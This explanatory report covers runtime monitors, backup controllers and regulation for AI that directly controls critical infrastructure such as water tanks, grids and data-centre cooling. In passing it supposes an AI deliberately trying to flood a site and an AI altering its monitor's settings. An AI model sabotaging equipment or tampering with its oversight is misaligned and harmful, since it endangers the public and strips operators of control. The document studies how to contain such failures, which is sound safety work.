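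The backup should not be a copy of the AI, because design faults are common in learned components, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). Engineers do not have to prove that the AI is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, since complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

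Consider a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The level can rise by at most 0.02 metres a second, and the backup needs 60 seconds to shut the inflow. The water can rise 1.2 metres in that time, so the monitor must switch to the backup at or below

10 − 0.02 × 60 = 8.8 metres.

At any level up to 8.8 metres, called the recoverable region, the backup can always prevent an overflow. This limit is calculated from the tank, the flow and the valve, and doesn't depend on the AI. The AI would lose control of the inflow at 8.8 metres whether it was acting on a bad reading or deliberately trying to flood the site.

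A real design needs a margin. If the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds and the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the limit becomes 10 − 0.02 × 70 − 0.1 = 8.5 metres.

A faster backup gives the AI more freedom. With a valve that closes in 20 seconds, the basic limit would rise from 8.8 to 9.6 metres. The limit can also depend on conditions. At half the maximum inflow, the water rises only 0.6 metres in a minute, so the AI could fill the tank to 9.4 metres, as long as the monitor checks again before the AI can increase the flow.

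*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) develops this idea by calculating the recoverable region for current conditions and choosing among several backups. After two rounds of simulation, the researchers tried the method on a physical robot following a path. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour drove it. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but it is weaker evidence for systems that can't simply stop, as a small robot usually can.

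The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it can do so once the system is safe and stable. If the tank's monitor returned control at 8.79 metres, control might switch between the AI and the backup every few seconds, so an engineer would choose a lower level, say 8 metres. Staff should also count the switches, because an AI that keeps reaching the limit probably has a fault that the backup would otherwise hide.

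### What the guarantee rests on

The 8.8-metre limit protects the tank only if four assumptions hold. The examples below leave out the safety margin and assume that water enters at the full rate until the valve has closed.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is correct | The gauge reads 0.5 metres low | The monitor switches at a true level of 9.3 metres, and the tank overflows 35 seconds later |
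| The model of the plant is correct | A storm raises the level by 0.03 metres a second | The tank overflows after 40 seconds |
| The backup works | The valve takes 90 seconds to close | The tank overflows after 60 seconds |
| The plant has a safe state to reach | The tank holds sewage, which keeps arriving | The sewage backs up into the streets |

An attacker who can change the monitor's settings can also defeat it, so the monitor should run on a device that neither the AI nor the office network can write to.

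Engineers can check most of this without understanding the AI. They can time the valve, compare the gauge with a measuring stick and look up the worst storm on record. They have to repeat the checks, though, because valves corrode and a future storm may be worse than any on record.

### Where stopping does harm

Some systems need a backup that keeps the service running, because shutting them down causes harm. Closing the inlet puts a water tank in a safe state, but cutting off a power grid's customers is the harm its operators are trying to prevent. Stopping a ventilator can leave a patient unable to breathe, and shutting down a telephone network blocks emergency calls.

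Suppose an AI controls batteries that supply 400 megawatts to a grid, and a standby gas plant needs ten minutes to replace them. Supplying the grid for those ten minutes takes 400 × 10/60, or about 67 megawatt-hours, so the monitor must switch to the gas plant while the batteries still hold at least that much. If the gas plant later closes, no amount of charge is enough, and the recoverable region disappears even though the AI and the monitor have not changed. The same happens when the backup is an operator who has forgotten how to do the job by hand.

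A monitor also covers only the equipment it measures. In their CSIRO review, Thapa and colleagues list runtime containment as an unsolved problem for critical infrastructure, partly because failures may spread through shared models and feedback loops. They want future work to specify which fallback states remain safe when other parts of the system are already impaired.

### Google's data centres

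Servers overheat without cooling, so a data centre can't simply switch it off, but conventional rules can run it if the AI fails. This made it a reasonable place for an early trial of direct control. When Google let its model set the cooling in 2018, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, listed eight safeguards. Two are the operators' power to override the AI and the conventional rules that then take over. The other six work as follows:

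- The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Software checks each chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks it again.
- The system continuously monitors whether the AI is keeping to its safety constraints.
- If the AI violates them, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
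- The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.

The monitoring, automatic handover and conventional rules together resemble Simplex. But Gamble and Gao don't show how they calculated the point at which the system must switch, or report how often any safeguard had to act.

Google also kept its data center cooling AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than before at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. The earlier version, which only made recommendations, had saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

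These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, which can include the effects of other changes. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% figure in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. They also documented a 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres using model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead with an explicit model of the plant.

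*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, fairer test, run with the building-management company Trane at a university's cooling plant and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For about three months at each site, control of the cooling alternated daily between a learned controller and Trane's rules. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

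That controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what happened afterwards, such as water temperatures. Software can enforce a limit on an action exactly, but it has to predict whether an action will break a limit on the outcome. Every five minutes the system sampled about 100,000 permitted actions and used a group of neural networks to predict the results. It kept an action only if

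average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit,

and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar allowance for disagreement. Suppose the water must stay below 8°C, and the networks predict 7.5°C on average with a disagreement of 0.4. With α = 1 the action passes, at 7.9, and with α = 2 it fails, at 8.3.

This protects the building only if the predictions are good. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the disagreement term gives no warning. In the trials the learned controller kept within the 24 limits about as often as Trane's rules did, which is acceptable for room comfort but would not be for a chlorine dose. The limits were also hard to write down at both sites. Some combinations of limits left the controller no permitted action, and the engineers had to work out with the building managers which ones were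 necessary.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the two trials are field experiments, not a broad rollout. Google's original 2018 controller is harder to trace. Google reports that its data centres used 9% more energy in 2025 than their computers alone needed, but that total doesn't show whether the controller is still running. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns data centre operators that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what they could achieve at their own sites.

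### Direct control of working plants since 2025

Learned controllers have since been used where more is at stake than in office cooling. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several learning agents were directly controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses a chemical called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, engineers trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions.

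Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's interlocks, which block or stop dangerous operations, remained intact. According to preliminary company figures, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced it. Fadhili shows that operators of a large plant will give learned agents direct control while keeping the existing safety equipment in place. Outsiders would need to know how often that equipment activated to judge how well it contains the agents.

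Cooling for AI computers has moved in the same direction. Phaidra, co-founded by Jim Gao, one of the engineers behind Google's system, uses rack power readings to adjust liquid cooling before a burst of computing heats the coolant. Phaidra (2026) reports that temperature overshoots in live data centres were 75–80% smaller than with a well-tuned conventional controller. Phaidra and its partners were testing a product they wanted to expand, so independent replication would be useful.

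Ali and colleagues have been more cautious with the hotel controller. It runs on 104 cooling units in shadow mode, which means it calculates commands but doesn't send them to the valves. This is a safe way to find absurd commands, but it can't show how a different command would have affected the room. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measured savings or comfort results yet. *LC-Opt* (2025) plans a similar sequence for data centres: simulation, tests with real control hardware, shadow mode, and then gradual use.

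The rules for giving the AI control suit a hotel, where a violation probably means an uncomfortable guest. The AI can take control of a unit after five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40%, and the unit returns to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. An operator can also give the AI control. A waterworks that copied these thresholds could allow bad doses more than half the time.

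### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant, which engineers build or adjust using that plant's data. They can use the twin to test commands that would be too risky to try on the real equipment. The Fadhili agents learned on a simulator before they controlled the plant, which suggests a simulator can be accurate enough for training.

The hotel's first digital twin predicted the effect of a command by looking up the most similar moments in the building's records. In those records, valves were often open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them to cool the rooms. In some units, the twin therefore linked open valves to hotter rooms instead of predicting that opening a valve would cool the room. In most units, moving the simulated valve had no effect. Ali and colleagues added physical rules to repair the twin, then abandoned it and had the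 second version of the controller learn directly from recorded operation.

A twin can also appear to confirm safety when it has only applied its own rules. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of a data centre's records through a learned model to estimate how much energy slightly different settings would have saved. No recommended setting breaks a safety limit, because the search excluded any that would. This confirms that the software follows its instructions, but it is not evidence about the real servers, since the learned model predicted all of the alternative outcomes.

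### Explanation tools

The most useful test of an explanation tool in this field comes from Luo and colleagues' cooling trials. The controller was supposed to choose its actions by comparing their predicted effects. The researchers ran a sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time and records how the prediction changes, and found that the model's predictions of energy use often didn't depend on the controller's actions at all, only on the other readings. The usual accuracy score had not revealed this, because Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so a model could predict the past well without learning what those settings did.

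The engineers turned the analysis into routine tests. In one, they started from a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F (about 5.6°C), moved the setting up and down by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. The results from a redesigned network, with separate sections for different predictions, matched their expectations much more closely.

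The tool worked here because specialists already knew roughly what the right answer was. They also ran it before the model took control, when they had time to think. By contrast, giving an operator an explanation during an alarm did not reliably improve decisions in the experiments on people working with AI. Each test covers one set of conditions, and Luo and colleagues could not measure how much any single fix contributed to the savings.

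### Why methods that work in research may not suit a plant

A waterworks might be unable to copy these tests, because it would have to query the model with altered inputs, which a vendor may not allow, and practise faults on equipment that the town needs every day. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar mismatch more generally. Researchers usually work offline, with repeatable experiments and models they can inspect, while infrastructure operators have continuous services, short testing windows, closed vendor models, old equipment and incomplete measurements.

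An old controller that reports the tank level only once a minute lowers the limit from 8.8 to 7.6 metres, because the reading may be 60 seconds old when the backup starts. Frequent false alarms might well lead staff to turn a detector off. If a model decides every five minutes, a detector that wrongly rejects one in 1,000 decisions would cause about 105 needless switches a year.

Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful in these conditions:

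| Criterion | What research usually examines | What an operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Accuracy and speed of detection | A short time from the start of unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, including people's decisions |
| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced an output | Help in deciding whether to trust, escalate, override or fall back |
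| Adversarial robustness | One kind of attack under controlled conditions | Safety when attackers combine methods, such as corrupted data and an insider's access |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signatures, registries and lists of components | Verified origins for models and data, control over updates and a quick way to reverse them |
| Incident response | Separate measures, often adapted from office cybersecurity | A way to quarantine the AI, preserve evidence and keep the service running |

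The review is a qualitative reading of 226 sources. Many of its operating constraints come from practitioners and policy documents, and only 23 sources covered how failures spread between systems. The criteria are meant for analysing safeguards and do not include pass marks.

An operator can set some of those marks with the tank formula. If a person has to approve the switch to the backup and takes five minutes, the water can rise for six minutes before the valve has closed. The monitor would have to request approval at 2.8 metres, so the AI could use little more than a quarter of the tank.

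## What regulators require and what they can check

Regulators could make pass marks like these mandatory and send inspectors to check compliance. So far, most of their rules on AI in infrastructure require documents, such as an inventory, a policy or a log. An American grid standard comes closest to requiring proof of a fallback, but it doesn't mention AI.

### Voluntary advice for industrial sites

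In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA, Australia's ASD and agencies from five other countries warn that staff who rely on AI may miss safety information and lose manual skills. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because the models can invent plausible answers.

Their advice addresses every part of effective control. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, and should know the conditions in which it fails. Owners should limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and get vendors to let them disable AI features. They should also be able to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual operation, and set thresholds for doing so.

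The agencies leave those thresholds to each owner and don't say how often to test the fallback. In their worked example, a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It will judge the project by whether downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. None of these measures would show whether the crew could still spot a failing generator without the model. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure would probably be worse.

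The agencies encourage owners to try tools that explain a model's decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for OT. All of the agencies' advice is voluntary, so an inspector can't penalise a plant for ignoring it, but the advice could still matter in court. Mondaq (2026) lists inadequate oversight, testing or validation as possible grounds for a negligence claim against a power generator whose AI fails, and a judge might use official guidance to decide what was adequate.

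### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

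The new dates depend on the type of system. From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including safety components in infrastructure. From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU product law, such as medical devices and lifts. A model that monitors pressure in a water main would have the earlier date, and one in a hospital scanner the later. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own EU laws.

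Makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much (automation bias), reject or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties help people see what an AI system is doing, judge it and intervene. They do much less to help people keep a service running afterwards. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require a waterworks to show that it can dose chlorine without its AI model.

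An inspector could read the logs and training records and try the stop function. Finding out whether a supervisor accepts bad advice would be harder, because it would take a test that deliberately recommends wrong doses, which the Act doesn't require. Makers of AI for infrastructure assess their own compliance, and no outside body approves the system before sale.

Some important models may fall outside these duties. The Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as protecting people or equipment while being "not necessary in order for the system to function". A vendor could argue that a dosing model isn't a safety component because the works can't run without it. On that reading, the case for regulating a model would weaken as a town came to depend on it more. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, so a court might well reject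 the argument.

The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private water company that bought a model in 2026 and kept it for 12 years might never have to meet those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### American law and the power grid

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing. But it also requires anyone who uses a critical AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy has to consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

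The bill as introduced would have required much more. Operators would have had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. Each year, they would also have had to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI. These requirements came close to defining effective control, but legislators removed them. Under the law as passed, an inspector can ask to see a policy, but a facility with a good policy and no working fallback could still comply.

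I know of no state law other than Montana's that places this duty on operators. A 2024 California law requires the state's emergency office, rather than operators, to analyse threats to infrastructure from generative AI. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version of its AI risk framework tailored to critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, but Montana's law gives operators there a reason to read it.

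Federal policy has focused on security. According to Mondaq, a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The order assigns tasks to agencies but doesn't require utilities to prove that they can operate without AI.

Power companies have binding rules that apply to AI, although the rules aren't specifically about it. NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them in the United States. Its cybersecurity standards restrict who can reach important control systems and require companies to manage changes to those systems. Mondaq notes that these duties may be hard to meet if a model changes often or runs with little human oversight. Change management is one of the easier duties to check, because an inspector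 can compare the change records with the software that is running.

NERC's cybersecurity standards focus on equipment whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that dispatches power in real time would probably qualify, while one that reviews outages planned for tomorrow might not. NERC also has no authority over waterworks or much of the local power distribution network.

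Another NERC standard, EOP-008, requires grid operators to demonstrate that they can cope with losing their main control centre. They must have a plan that gets full backup working within two hours. Every year they must test the plan, record how long the changeover takes and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. An inspector can then check the test results, including the changeover time, as well as the written plan.

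This doesn't prove an operator can manage without AI, because the backup centre may run the same model. The operator could check this with only a small change to the test, by switching off its AI tools for those two hours.

On 19 November 2026, FERC's enforcement office published its first advice on AI, which concerns energy trading, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). Companies should regularly test AI trading strategies on past data and audit them, and they can't defend market manipulation by saying that the AI chose the trades. Software that trades a battery's power may also decide when the battery charges, so the advice will apply to some AI that controls equipment. But the advice is designed to catch manipulation, and a strategy could pass every audit and still leave the battery empty when the grid needs it.

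Penalties may also discourage operators from switching off a suspect model. Generators that have committed to supply power during shortages can face financial penalties if they fail to deliver, according to Mondaq's discussion of AI-driven bidding.

### State commissions begin to ask

American states regulate most local utilities through commissions. According to Mondaq, no state commission had specifically addressed utilities' use of AI in their operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona had a formal inquiry, which it opened on 24 March.

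The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) asked electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases. The announcement presented AI mainly as a way to improve service. The commission promised a workshop before the end of the year, which Mondaq expected in October. Neither the announcement nor the planned workshop requires companies to change how they run their AI.

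On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission wants to know what kinds of AI the utilities use and for what, and will use the answers to decide whether it needs further rules. It also sees the utilities' growing dependency on AI as a risk, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026).

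In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review. It would cover electricity, gas and water systems, according to Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the petition asks for details of each AI system, its level of human oversight and the protocols that govern it. Utilities would not have to answer unless the regulator acted on the request.

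An inventory is a sensible start, but regulators couldn't tell from a report that "a human approves each action" how carefully the person checked. They would learn more about how much a utility depends on the model by also asking when it last ran without the model, for how long, and what happened.

### Britain's use of general rules

Britain relies more on its existing rules. Ofgem, the gas and electricity regulator, published guidance on AI in May 2025 that added no new legal duties. Security regulations from 2018 already require larger energy companies to manage risks to the computer systems behind essential services and to limit the effects of incidents. Inspectors assess the companies against a set of outcomes, which include testing their response plans through exercises.

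This approach can cover a new kind of model without a new law. An inspector could ask to see an exercise in which the AI failed. But a company can choose other scenarios, such as a stolen password, and may never practise working without its forecasting model unless the inspector asks.

### What an inspector could test

| Rule | Part of effective control covered | What an inspector could test | Proof that the service can run without AI |
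|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and partners | All parts, as advice | Nothing, unless another rule or contract adopts it | Recommends a fallback but sets no test |
| EU AI Act | Seeing, judging and intervening | Logs, training records and the stop function | Not required |
| Montana's 2025 law | Planning for risk | Whether a reasonable policy exists | Not required |
| NERC cybersecurity standards | Control over access and changes | Records against the running system | Not required |
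| NERC's EOP-008 | Carrying on after losing a control centre | Changeover time and two hours on backup | Only if the backup runs without the AI |
| New York's reporting order | The regulator's view of AI use | Reports against the systems on site | Not required |
| British security regulations | Managing incidents and recovering | Plans and exercise records | Only if the exercise includes losing the AI |

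Even the records may be incomplete. *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (Utility Dive, 2026) reports one unnamed expert's view that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". An inspector can easily test this by choosing a past decision and asking the utility to trace it.

EEPower's trade article *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) proposes one main rule: any AI action that changes the grid's state should trace back to a human decision or a protocol people approved beforehand, with a tamper-proof record. Because protocols can be approved in advance, the rule is workable for actions the grid needs within seconds. An inspector could use the record to find an AI that had exceeded its authority, but not to tell whether anyone could keep the power on after stopping that AI.

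### The case against heavy duties

Rules can also delay tools that make a service safer. Suppose again that dosing by hand causes a serious accident once in 100 years at each works, and dosing by a model causes one in 500. A two-year approval delay at 1,000 works would then result in about 20 accidents instead of four. Paperwork can also take up the time of the few engineers who understand the model, at utilities that already have trouble hiring them.

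EEPower adds that AI changes in months while regulators take years to write rules, so a detailed technical rule may soon be out of date. A rule designed for large utilities in one state may also work poorly for rural cooperatives in another. The article favours broad principles, such as human authority and accountability for results, and treats a forecasting model differently from one that balances the grid. Its pictures come from a company that sells technology to utilities, so it may not represent what operators want.

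The estimate of 16 extra accidents assumes that regulators already know the model is safer, but the approval process is meant to determine whether it is. If the model's true rate were one accident in 50 years, the same delay would prevent 20 accidents. A regulator could reduce the harm from the delay by letting utilities run new models in an advisory role or in shadow mode while it reviews the evidence for direct control.

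The argument about delay applies much less to a duty to test the fallback. A works installing its first dosing model already has people who dose by hand, so it could pass the test on the first day and start using the model. Passing would become difficult only if the works later stopped training those people or scrapped the old controller. The test would still cost money every year, and a small works might need to share trained operators with its neighbours. Regulators could limit the test to AI whose loss would interrupt an essential service, which would exempt a tool that marks cracks in sewer videos.
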